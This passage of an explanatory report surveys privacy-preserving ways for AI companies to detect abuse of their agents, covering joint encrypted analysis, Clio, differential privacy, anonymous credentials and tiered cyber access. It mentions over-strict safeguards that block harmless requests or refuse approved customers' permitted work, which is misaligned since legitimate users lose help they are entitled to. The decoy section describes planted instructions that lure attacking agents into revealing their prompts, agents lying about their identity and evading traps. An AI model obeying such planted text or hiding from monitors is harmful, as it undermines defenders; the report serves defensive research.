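Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums come to 11, the total number of attempts, but none of the pieces reveals another company's count. With more steps, the companies could learn whether the total is above ten without learning the total itself. Any two companies that know the total could subtract their own counts from it to work out the third's.

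Homomorphic encryption achieves something similar by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A single server can then do all the calculations, but they are much slower than ordinary ones.

### What Project Aurora found

The best-known test of such methods against crime that spans several institutions is *Project Aurora* (2023), run by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The project examined whether banks could catch more money launderers by analysing protected data together. It used artificial payments among people, businesses and banks in several countries, with laundering schemes planted in them.

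The first tests of detection used no encryption. Fixed rules that each bank applied to its own payments caught at most 25 percent of the launderers. Machine learning caught more than twice as many, even when each bank worked alone. The best model, which treated payments as links in a network, caught about 80 percent when it had access to payments across all the countries.

To protect privacy, the researchers then wanted to encrypt everything homomorphically, but the encrypted data was too large to process, even on machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. Instead they encrypted account numbers and other identifying details, and added random noise to the payment data. In some arrangements they also used federated learning, in which each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the changes to the model. They did not test private set intersection or multi-party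 computation.

The table shows their results. The last column compares false alarms with those from separate banks using fixed rules.

| Arrangement | Launderers caught | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate banks with fixed rules | up to 25% | none |
| Separate banks with machine learning | more than twice as many | about 40% |
| Protected data pooled in each country | about 60% | close to 80% |
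| National pools that train a shared model | about 70% | more than 75% |
| Protected data pooled across countries | about 75% | about 80% |
| Data stays at each bank; banks train a shared model | slightly under 70% | 40% |

BIS concluded that joint analysis could catch up to three times as many launderers as the current approach. Much of that improvement came from replacing fixed rules with machine learning, which a bank can do without sharing data. Pooling data added a smaller but still considerable benefit, especially in reducing false alarms. Protecting the data reduced accuracy only slightly, with the best result falling from about 80 to 75 percent.

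The most private arrangement, which kept all payment records at the banks, reduced false alarms no more than machine learning did when each bank used it alone. It also often failed to show how launderers at different banks were connected. AI companies would face the same difficulty with an attack split across their platforms, where investigators mainly need to find the connections.

Project Aurora probably overstates how well joint analysis works, because its designers chose the laundering schemes and assumed that criminals' methods would stay the same. Payment records are also short and standardised. Encrypted analysis of long conversations would require far more computing, and no similar project seems to have tried it on agents' records.

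BIS also warns that encrypted personal data may not count as anonymous, since anyone with the key can trace it back to a person. Even the model updates shared in federated learning can sometimes reveal the data used to compute them.

### Later tests and real payments

Later results are more modest. *Project Hertha*, run by the BIS and the Bank of England, simulated 1.8 million bank accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. It tested whether a national payment system could help banks by spotting patterns across all of them, using as few details about each payment as possible. Banks working alone found 44 percent of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39 percent. Warnings from the payment system helped banks find 12 percent more, which would raise their share to about 49 percent.

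In every comparison the models flagged 1 percent of accounts, about the same share as were illicit. So if banks found 49 percent of the illicit accounts, about half the accounts they flagged were innocent. The payment system helped more with schemes unlike those in the training data, improving their detection by 26 percent. This matters for AI monitoring because attackers keep changing their methods.

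Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated learning with 13 financial institutions (Swift, 2025). Their shared model was twice as good at recognising known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, but all ten million transactions in the test were artificial. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase.

Tests on real payments are still at an early stage. BIS's *Project Aurora* (2025) announces a second phase with trials in real conditions, but BIS does not appear to have published any results. In the Netherlands, van Egmond, Rooijakkers and Sangers worked with ABN AMRO and Rabobank, two of the banks that founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, to study whether multi-party computation was a feasible way to detect money laundering.

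Germany may provide better evidence. IT Finanzmagazin's *Eurostars-Förderung* (2026) describes a two-year project by the companies Spotixx and Roseman Labs, begun in October 2026, to develop a platform where banks can analyse suspicious patterns together. In November, Commerzbank, Deutsche Bank and the German savings banks' association founded a joint company to share warnings about accounts that fraudsters use. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Gegen Finanzkriminalität* (2026), the company's product, which is still in development, will use multi-party computation to compare information, and each bank will decide for itself how to respond to a warning.

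None of these projects seems to have published how many criminals it caught or innocent customers it flagged in real payments. An AI exchange that adopted their methods would therefore have good evidence that the mathematics works, but little evidence of how well it detects crime in practice.

### Summaries of conversations

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use its models without employees reading individual conversations. The system relies on AI to remove personal details and on minimum group sizes, rather than on encryption (*Clio*, 2024).

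In Clio, a language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then grades each summary for privacy, from 1 (contains names or locations) to 5 (contains only general details).

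A minimum group size offers less protection than it seems. If the minimum is 50 conversations, an attacker can submit 49 similar ones to create a group with only one conversation from someone else. The summary might then reveal what that person wrote, unless the models remove it. If the system also counts users, the attacker needs many accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's summaries, so companies should not treat such summaries as anonymous.

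A careful attacker is also likely to be in a small group. Clio could show that thousands of people ask for help with network scans, but it would drop a unique attack along with the other small groups. It works better against large-scale abuse. Anthropic has said that Clio helped it find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. To act on this, its safety staff had to trace the group back to particular accounts, which gave up part of the privacy protection.

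### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces Clio's informal safeguards with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can change the result of an analysis, usually by adding random noise. For an analysis *M* and any possible result *r*, the guarantee is:

Pr[*M*(*D*) = *r*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) = *r*]

*D* and *D′* are two data sets that differ only in one person's records, *e* is about 2.718, and Pr means probability. The designers choose ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.65, so a result that has a 10 percent probability without a woman's records has at most a 16.5 percent probability with them. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether her records were included.

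A provider might want to publish how many of its customers asked an agent to scan a water utility's network. With ε at 0.5, a standard method adds noise that shifts the count by an average of two. A true count of 1,000 might appear as 998 or 1,003, which is accurate enough for nearly any purpose, but a true count of one might appear as −1 or 4, so nobody could tell from the published figure whether that customer existed.

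The same formula limits how well a monitor can detect a single attacker. If a monitor raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time when the attacker is absent, then with ε at 0.5 it can raise an alarm at most 1.65 percent of the time when the attacker is present. To catch the attacker 80 percent of the time, *e*<sup>ε</sup> would have to be at least 80, which requires an ε of about 4.4 and gives everyone else much weaker protection. Better software cannot avoid this conflict, because a monitor's output must depend heavily on a person's data to detect that person reliably.

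The guarantee is weaker for groups. If it protects each account separately and an attacker uses ten accounts, the factor becomes *e*<sup>10 × 0.5</sup>, or about 148, which is too large to rule out reliable detection. A differentially private system might therefore reveal a large campaign while hiding single accounts, but it could equally reveal ten union members who use an agent to organise a strike.

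*DP-PSI* (2022) applies differential privacy to private set intersection, because the ordinary version reveals every match exactly. This could be useful for measuring how much two lists overlap, but the added uncertainty would make it unsuitable for companies that need to know whether a particular banned card appears elsewhere.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can run almost any ordinary program, including a language model, on pooled data. A trusted execution environment is a protected area in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory, so the computer's owner cannot read it. Each AI company would first get a signed fingerprint of the running program from the chip, and would send its records only if the fingerprint matched a program the company had inspected. That program could then group conversations from all the companies, release warnings about suspicious clusters and delete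 the rest.

Banks have begun experimenting with this approach. Google Cloud says its work with Swift on fraud detection combines federated learning with confidential computing, which means processing data in such protected areas.

Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which designs the protection and controls the keys behind its signatures. They would also have to trust whoever wrote and checked the program, since a secure chip will run harmful programs too. Finally, they would have to trust whoever operates the data centre. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the main danger is from the data centre's staff or a government that can enter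 the building.

The table compares the methods as AI companies might use them.

| Method | What it can find | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging hashes | Exact matches | Potentially the whole list, through guessing | Very little |
| Private set intersection | Exact matches between lists | The matches and the size of each list | Sending the data |
| Threshold matching | Accounts with many matches to a fixed list | Matches above the threshold | Complex software and human review |
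| Joint encrypted computation | Totals and patterns across companies | The agreed result, and more if participants collude | Heavy computing and communication |
| Clio's summaries | Common kinds of use | Private details that the filters miss | Running a model on every conversation |
| Differential privacy | Trends in large groups | A limited amount about each person | Less accurate results |
| Secure hardware | Whatever ordinary software can find | The program's output, and more if the protection fails | Trust in the manufacturer, programmers and operator |

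Private set intersection is the most practical choice for companies that already have suspects and want to know whether others have banned them too. It needs little computing and leaves ordinary customers out of the comparison. Only joint computation or secure hardware could search for an unknown campaign spread in small pieces across companies. Full encryption proved impractical for Aurora's payments, so an exchange comparing whole conversations would probably need secure hardware.

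### Control over the search

These methods restrict who can see the data, but not what participants may search for. Private set intersection can match the payment cards of donors to an opposition party as easily as those of hackers. A secure chip could run a search for malware one month and for women seeking abortions the next. The people a search identifies lose their privacy just as they would with an ordinary database, even if everyone else's records stay hidden.

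IT Finanzmagazin reports that the German banks already plan to expand their joint company beyond fraud, step by step, by adding applications related to compliance with banks' legal duties. These may well include useful work against money laundering, and the banks say they will limit what they use data for. But customers whose bank joins a system to stop romance scams could later find it used for other purposes.

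AI companies could make such changes harder by requiring every member to approve each new type of search, publishing a description of each type, and keeping a permanent log of searches. With secure hardware, members can refuse to send data when the program's fingerprint changes. These rules would need the force of a contract or a law. Otherwise, the members could agree to drop them, or a government could order them to.

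Private comparison also makes oversight harder in one respect. An auditor can read the list of targets in an ordinary shared database, but in private set intersection each company sees only its own list. An auditor would therefore need a legal right to examine every participant's list before it enters the system.

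## Credentials that limit abuse without tracking users

With private set intersection, two companies can discover that they have banned the same payment card, but an attacker with a new card can open a new account. Checking everyone's passport would make that harder, but would also give the companies a record of every customer's identity. An anonymous credential could avoid this by digitally proving that its holder meets a condition, such as being a paying customer or staying under a usage limit, without revealing who the holder is. The American cryptographer David Chaum worked out the basic idea in the 1980s.

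### How Privacy Pass works

Privacy Pass is a set of protocols for issuing and checking anonymous tokens. Its original purpose was to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses, from repeated CAPTCHAs. According to Mozilla (2026), Apple uses it to authenticate users of Private Cloud Compute, its cloud service for AI requests, without linking their activity to their identity.

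Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe four parties: a client, an attester that checks whether the client meets the condition, an issuer that signs tokens, and a website that accepts them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) applies the scheme to AI agents, with the AI platform as attester. Suppose a woman called Ana has an agent that searches a railway's website, and her platform gives each user 100 tokens an hour:

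1. The website requests a token from an issuer it trusts.
2. Ana's agent logs in to the AI platform, which checks that she has not used up her hourly allowance.
3. The agent picks a long random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs the disguised number.
4. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature form the token.
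5. The agent sends the token to the website, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

This way of disguising a number is called a blind signature. In a toy version, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. The agent picks 5 as its random number and 2 to disguise it. Each arrow below means taking the remainder after division by 33.

- The agent disguises its number: 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 40 → 7
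- The issuer signs the result: 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543 → 28
- The agent removes the disguise: 28 ÷ 2 = 14
- The website checks the signature: 14<sup>3</sup> = 2,744 → 5

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website only 5 and 14. They cannot match the two pairs even if they compare records, because a suitable disguise could have turned any other token into the issuer's 7. Real systems use numbers with more than 600 digits.

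The platform knows Ana's name, and she has to trust it not to pass it on. The issuer trusts the platform to count her tokens honestly, and the website trusts the issuer. Ana doesn't have to trust the issuer or the website, but her agent has to guard against tracking. An issuer could make her tokens recognizable by signing them with a key it uses for nobody else, so agents need a way to check that everyone gets the same key. If the agent fetched each token just before using it, the issuer and the website could also compare times to match her token request to her visit.

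The timing problem is worse when one AI company checks its own customers, signs their tokens and runs the model. Davidson and colleagues advise against account logins in this arrangement because logins could link a customer to a token. Tokens also don't hide what people type or how they pay, so a customer who asks an agent to edit her CV or pays by card still identifies herself.

Cloudflare points out that ordinary Privacy Pass tokens cannot be withdrawn from one person. If Ana's agent attacks the railway's website, the website can refuse that request, but the agent may have 99 tokens left. Several people can also give their tokens to one attacker.

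### A different label for each service

A service that allows one account per person needs to recognise someone who comes back. For this, Ana can use a service-specific pseudonym, a label computed from a secret on her phone and the service's name. One simple formula is:

label = (number derived from the service's name)<sup>secret</sup>, reduced to the remainder after division by a fixed number

Suppose Ana's secret is 11 and the fixed number is 47. The name of one AI provider, North, gives the number 6, and the name of another, South, gives 8. North sees 6<sup>11</sup> → 14, and South sees 8<sup>11</sup> → 37. Ana's label at North will always be 14. With realistically large numbers, nobody without her secret could tell that the two labels belong to the same person.

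Ana could invent a new secret for each account. To prevent this, an issuer checks that she has not enrolled before and signs one secret for her without seeing it. Her phone sends the service each label with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the label comes from a signed secret but reveals nothing else about that secret.

Suppose an attacker wants a thousand accounts at North, so that each handles one harmless-looking piece of a hacking job. His second application produces the same label as his first, so North rejects it. If North closes his account, it can keep the label on a blocklist. He would need about a thousand people's credentials to get a thousand accounts. Monitors that keep a record on each user, such as Magnet, would also be harder to evade.

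However, the attacker can still have one account at North and one at South. If the two companies compare their lists, the labels 14 and 37 do not match, so the accounts appear to belong to two unrelated customers. The companies could agree to compute labels from a shared name, but then every innocent customer would also have an identifier that worked across platforms. No formula of this kind can make labels match only for attackers, because the label does not depend on what its holder does.

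Service-specific pseudonyms therefore work much better against abuse within one company than against campaigns across several. They are still useful, because all the known accounts behind GTG-1002 were at Anthropic.

### Blocking or unmasking an abuser

Several designs let a service respond to abuse without identifying everyone in advance. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites Nymble, a 2007 system that let websites block anonymous visitors without learning their internet addresses. Nymble used two operators, one that saw the visitor's address and another that knew which website the visitor wanted. After complaining about a visitor, a website could recognise that visitor's later connections for a limited period, while earlier ones stayed anonymous. Users had to trust the two operators not to combine their records.

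Anonymous Credit Tokens, which an IETF working group is considering, carry a balance that the service cannot see. With each request, the holder proves that the balance is high enough, and the service returns a new credential with less credit. The service can deduct a little for a routine request and a lot for a suspicious one. If it is confident that it is under attack, it returns nothing, and the holder can no longer use the credential. In Cloudflare's tests, the server took about 1.8 milliseconds to process each use, which is fast enough for most purposes but roughly 48 times as long as an ordinary Privacy Pass token takes.

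Mozilla's proposal, PACT, would let several websites share one moderator, the party that manages these credentials. Bad behaviour on one site would then reduce access to all of them, although none could follow a visitor from site to site. A similar system shared by AI companies might limit a split attack. If an attacker starts with 100 credits and each company deducts 25 for each mildly suspicious request, the credits run out after four such requests, even if each went to a different company.

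Nobody appears to have tested these credentials against attacks by agents. Running out of credit would stop an attacker, but the attacker could start again if a second credential were easy to get. Investigators would have no connected record of the campaign. A security researcher could run out of credit just as quickly, and might find it hard to appeal because no company would have the full history.

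Other credentials reveal their holder after too many uses. *STAR* (2026), a design for anonymous usage limits on secure hardware, cites one such method, k-times anonymous authentication, which Teranishi, Furukawa and Sako published in 2004. A related method, the rate-limiting nullifier, relies on the fact that two points determine a line but one does not.

Suppose Ana may make one request an hour and her secret is 7. Her line for this hour is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and each request gives the service one point on it. If the first point is (2, 13), her secret could still be anything, because the service does not know how steep the line is. If she makes a second request and reveals (5, 22), the service can calculate the slope and then the secret:

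slope = (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3

secret = 13 − (3 × 2) = 7

To allow 100 requests, the system gives her 100 lines, and the 101st request has to reuse one. The service can then block her secret, and an issuer that recorded a matching value when she enrolled can name her. Nobody can unmask her while she stays within the limit. But she has to trust her software to count correctly, and a thief who copied her credential could expose her by overusing it. The method also detects only overuse, so a careful attacker who needs just thirty requests will remain anonymous.

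Under identity escrow, a court decides when to unmask someone. Ana encrypts her name so that only an escrow agent can read it, and proves that the encrypted name matches her credential. The AI company stores the encrypted name. If a court finds enough evidence of a crime, it orders the escrow agent to decrypt the name. Cryptographers have known how to build such systems since the 1990s.

Escrow could help investigators connect a campaign across companies, but only after each company had found its own part. Investigators might learn that five suspicious accounts belong to the same person, while the owners of accounts nobody suspected would stay anonymous. The main danger is that the escrow agent could reveal names secretly or under political pressure. Dividing the key among three escrow agents, so that revealing a name requires any two of them, would reduce this risk. American law would also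 have to require a court order, since a subpoena is currently enough to get a customer's name.

| Design | What a service can do after abuse | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | Refuse the request | The attester, to keep their names private |
| Service-specific pseudonym | Ban the label | The issuer, to enrol people fairly |
| Nymble | Block the visitor for a limited period | Two operators, not to combine records |
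| Anonymous Credit Tokens | Deduct credit or refuse renewal | The service or moderator, to deduct fairly |
| Disclosure after a set number of uses | Block the holder, perhaps learn the name | Their own software, to count correctly |
| Identity escrow | Ask a court to have the name opened | The escrow agents and the courts |

In every design, the service also has to trust whoever issues the credentials, because an issuer that gives one attacker a thousand of them defeats the limit.

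### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential that proves its holder is a real person. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, and the holder would have a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody could link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the services worked together. A government could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. Iris scans or other biometrics would be optional.

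A person could also use the credential to vouch for an AI agent. In the proposal's fictional marketplace, TradeHub, users' assistants negotiate with each other, and fraudsters send agents that claim to represent customers who do not exist. With personhood credentials, TradeHub could check that each assistant represents a real person, and suspend that person's credential if they fail to deal with harm the assistant causes. TradeHub could also see when several agents belong to the same person, so a seller could not invent rival bidders. But a cheated buyer could not use the credential to find out whom to sue.

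Futurism's *CAPTCHAs Becoming Useless as AI Gets Smarter, Scientists Warn* called the proposal a "hugely imperfect solution" for anyone worried about mass surveillance. In June 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticised the wider idea of one identity per person. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* reported that he saw dangers even in systems that use zero-knowledge proofs. According to BeInCrypto, he feared such systems would weaken pseudonymity and make coercion easier.

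Both fears are reasonable. Today a teacher can have one account under her own name and another for discussing her illness, but a strict limit of one account per service would end that. Coercion is a danger because labels are calculated from the secret. An official who forces Ana to reveal that her secret is 11 can calculate her labels, 14 and 37, and find her accounts at North and South. Secure hardware that never releases the secret would help, though an official could still make her log in.

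Buterin prefers several kinds of issuer to a single system. Adler and colleagues also favour several issuers, each with its own limit, so that people have a choice and can hold more than one credential. This weakens the limit by a predictable amount. If North accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open up to five accounts, which is still far fewer than a thousand.

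### Anonymous credentials for agents

Most work on agents' identities instead aims to make agents traceable. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes credentials that create an auditable chain back to a person or organisation, and recommendations that every agent have a named owner on record. Agent identifiers and registries take the same approach.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes an alternative for agents that visit websites. An organisation called an anchor checks the agent's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company. The agent can then prove to a website that an accepted anchor has approved it, without revealing its operator. A label based on the website's name and the current time period stops the agent from using the same approval to collect several credentials there.

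Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge drawbacks. Websites could limit each agent's requests, but could not keep a list of banned agents or audit what a particular agent did. Patterns such as credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts, would be harder to detect. An operator could also get several credentials if registration were cheap and easy. These drawbacks matter more to a bank than to a news site that only wants to avoid overload.

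Small technical choices can also determine whether an agent is traceable. Rescorla and Barnes noticed that the label in a draft their system builds on did not appear to include the service's name. Porcelli explains that a label without that name either identifies the same visitor across websites or limits the visitor to one website per period.

Under PACT, an agent can carry its user's credentials, in which case its misbehaviour counts against the user, or its operator can vouch for it. Mozilla began sketching PACT with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May 2026, and says the system still needs rigorous security analysis. The draft from Rescorla and Barnes has also had little such analysis. Cloudflare has built a small demonstration in which an agent receives credit for three requests and uses it to read a pizza menu. These projects show that the method can work, but they have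 not yet shown how well it withstands determined attackers.

### The EU wallet in late 2026

The European Union may be the largest source of suitable credentials. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a free and optional phone app that stores official documents. A resident could use the wallet to prove that she holds a valid identity without handing over a passport scan.

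The deadline is December 24, 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 countries would miss it. In early December, a senior Latvian official said practically no country would be ready, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on certification requirements.

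The first wallets will also lack some of the privacy features that anonymous accounts need. Porcelli explains that a wallet must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service, but the current design lets users delete a pseudonym and get another, so a banned customer could return under a new one. Specifications for zero-knowledge proofs exist, but the EU's model app does not enable these proofs. Without them, two services that see the same signed credential can recognise it and link the visits.

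Porcelli proposes a workaround in which one registered issuer checks the wallet and hands out blind-signed tokens that work at many websites. The tokens would hide people's visits from the issuer, but they would not enforce a per-person limit until wallets stop issuing replacement pseudonyms. AI companies cannot yet rely on the wallet to give each European exactly one anonymous account.

### Rented credentials, exclusion and the power of issuers

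Even a perfect limit per person fails if people sell their credentials, as happened at Idena, an online community that tested whether its members were human. Porcelli cites research that found 23 entities controlling at least about 40 percent of Idena's accounts by May 2022. Many of these entities ran other people's accounts, at best by paying them for access to their keys. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small jobs, including credential fraud and getting past login checks, for a median payment of $25. At that price, a thousand rented credentials would cost $25,000.

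A state-backed group like GTG-1002 could easily afford that, though any of the thousand people it recruited could inform on it. The same cost might ruin a spammer who earns a few cents per account. Issuers can make theft and rental harder by requiring people to confirm regularly that they still hold their credentials. Some experimental designs also discourage rental by letting a renter steal the owner's secret. Limits per credential therefore look useful against cheap mass abuse but weak against well-funded attackers.

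Honest people without documents could lose access altogether. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identification, and that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. The EU wallet also excludes many people from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone. If AI tools become necessary for work or school, losing access to them would be a serious disadvantage.

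Services could accept other evidence, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or a solved CAPTCHA. But if a token hides which check its holder passed, attackers will choose the easiest one, and AI systems can now solve CAPTCHAs. Services might strike a better compromise by allowing limited use without a credential and requiring one only for heavier use or risky tools.

Issuers could also abuse their position. A government that cancels a dissident's credential could shut her out of every service that requires one, even without knowing what she had said on any of them. In Porcelli's design, she could keep using the tokens she already had, but only until they expired. Device makers could act as issuers by vouching for their customers. Mozilla objects to such schemes because websites could then refuse anyone with unapproved hardware or software. Google abandoned a plan of this kind in 2023,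 while Apple has used a more private version since 2022.

Having several independent issuers reduces this power, and public lists of their keys make it harder to mark individuals secretly. Neither measure helps if services accept only the government's credential. AI companies that adopt these systems should therefore accept credentials from at least two unrelated issuers, even though this lets some people open a second account. They should also let people appeal when an issuer refuses or cancels a credential.

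## Detection that needs few records of ordinary users

Some ways to stop attackers don't require pooling everyone's conversations. Defenders can watch for agents on the networks under attack and warn one another about attackers' methods. AI companies can also reserve their most dangerous capabilities for customers who verify their identity.

### Decoy systems

Honeypots are decoys with no real users, so nearly everyone who logs in to one is an intruder or an automated scanner. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect honeypots to produce almost no false alarms.

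It is harder to tell whether the visitor is an AI agent. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of the non-profit Palisade Research planted instructions in the text that their decoy server showed to visitors. Ordinary bots ignore these instructions and people are unlikely to obey them, but an agent may follow them. The server could then prompt the agent to reveal its operator's instructions. The researchers also timed the replies, because people cannot answer as fast as a language model.

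By early 2026 the project had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and found 14 possible AI agents, three of which both tests confirmed, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. That is about one possible agent per 1.5 million attempts, which suggests that autonomous attacks were rare, but the server mostly attracted routine scanning of low-value targets, and newer agents may have escaped notice. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted instructions are unreliable against recent models such as Claude Opus 5, and a failed attempt alerts the agent that it is in a trap.

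Their own decoys instead collect evidence from the agent's ordinary work. One fake service releases its keys only to visitors who name their AI model and write a few short documents, such as a risk assessment. Software then compares the wording with samples from known models. The system picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of attacks on two such decoys, using both the stated name and the wording.

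Another decoy identifies the harness, the program that runs a model and its tools. One of its tests leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor stops waiting, since harnesses have different time limits. The decoy correctly identified the harness in 92 percent of attacks by four harnesses.

Attackers can tell their agents to lie. When Pasquini and colleagues ordered six models to give a false name, the models did so in 92 percent of runs. Their wording still identified them in 77 percent, but in the main tests with 15 models, wording alone identified them only about half the time. The researchers sent every agent to the decoys, so the results do not show how often real attackers would find the decoys on their own.

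From the name of the model used in an attack, investigators can learn which company may have the attacker's account. They can then ask that one company about that one incident. If the model is freely downloadable, there may be no account to find. The name does not identify the attacker, because many people use the same model.

Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised 97 percent of open-source decoys when its instructions listed the warning signs, and 19 percent when they didn't. Fake passwords and documents inside a real network are harder to recognise, because an attacker can test a password only by using it. Tracebit (2026), which sells such decoys, ran each model about ten times per scenario and found that the decoys exposed AI attackers and slowed them down. It excluded runs in which the model refused or the provider blocked it.

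Innocent people can still appear in a decoy's records. An attacker may work through a hijacked home router, so the network address may belong to a family that knows nothing about the attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also mention that attackers once fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into research decoys, and other organisations then blocked those companies. A decoy's operator should therefore check an address before publishing it.

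### Alerts that describe behaviour

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an alert standard under which a provider that finds an attack would publish how the agents behaved, and other companies would search their own traffic for the same behaviour. Banks similarly search their records when FinCEN sends them the names of suspects, but these alerts would not need to name anyone.

The proposal ranks clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change, a ranking that security specialists call the Pyramid of Pain. Network addresses and file fingerprints are at the bottom. An attacker can rent a new address in minutes, and Google has found malware designed to have a language model rewrite its code every hour. Habits such as the choice and order of tools are harder to change. Steps that the attacker cannot skip are at the top. For instance, someone who wants to steal a database has to find it, gain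 access and move the data out, whatever address or program they use.

A useful alert might describe an agent that collected passwords from one configuration file, tried each on every nearby machine within seconds, and then listed the tables in any database it reached. It would also include the model version and harness. If the alert described only attackers using Claude Code to explore networks, another provider that searched for matching users would find thousands of system administrators and security testers, and would have to either ignore the alert or investigate them all.

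Delayed warnings also do harm. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after it detected the attack. If attackers reach one new organisation a day, a two-month delay leaves about sixty without a warning. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that attackers may be able to replace one model with another, so a ban by one company may achieve little if the other companies don't know about the attack.

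Late alerts also give providers a reason to keep transcripts longer. If alerts arrived within a week, providers could delete records sooner and still use the alerts.

A provider may need to warn likely victims before it publishes the details, to avoid tipping off attackers. The industry also has to agree on what to report. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after several technical standards for agents, or the Frontier Model Forum could write the first version of an alert standard. Up to the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* included a brief on securing agents but no such standard.

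### Identity checks for the riskiest capabilities

Tiered access applies strict safeguards to ordinary customers and relaxes them for people who prove their identity and explain their work. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity. The table uses the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and OpenAI's terms for its programme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks |
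|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Photo identification or business details |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Proof of security work, staff background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids and similar systems | In-depth review with the US government |
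| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, malware analysis | For individuals, identity check and hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Separate approval and stronger verification |

These checks affect few people compared with a rule that every customer must show a passport. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces used the programme. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model to test their own defences, began with about 50 participants and added 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

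The access tiers greatly affect how often models complete openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test that asked models for help with tasks such as bypassing logins and combining software flaws into an attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. The test does not show how well the tiers stop a split attack, in which each request looks routine.

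Although only applicants show identification, automated safeguards have to screen everyone's requests to decide which ones to block. Each company can do this within its own service, but the safeguards make mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new cybersecurity filter flagged a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding, and OpenAI says its default safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic also warns that the model may refuse even approved customers' requests for work their tier allows. Neither company appears to have published how often such mistakes happen.

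In biology, Anthropic's main safeguard is to pass risky requests to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Opus 5, so professional researchers could not yet rely on Fable 5. In August 2026 the company retrained its filter, and harmless questions reached the weaker model about 85 percent less often, according to Forkast. That figure does not show how many harmless questions the filter still catches, but The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that it still blocks some low-risk ones. Researchers can now apply for fuller access through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

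Someone who wrongly fails verification may have little recourse. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts because of its own technical error. It apologised and invited people to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. At the time, people who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, though it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

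Approved customers also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps their data by default to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares the programme to the extra scrutiny that banks give high-risk customers. The comparison is fair, but Anthropic's approved customers have at least chosen to apply.

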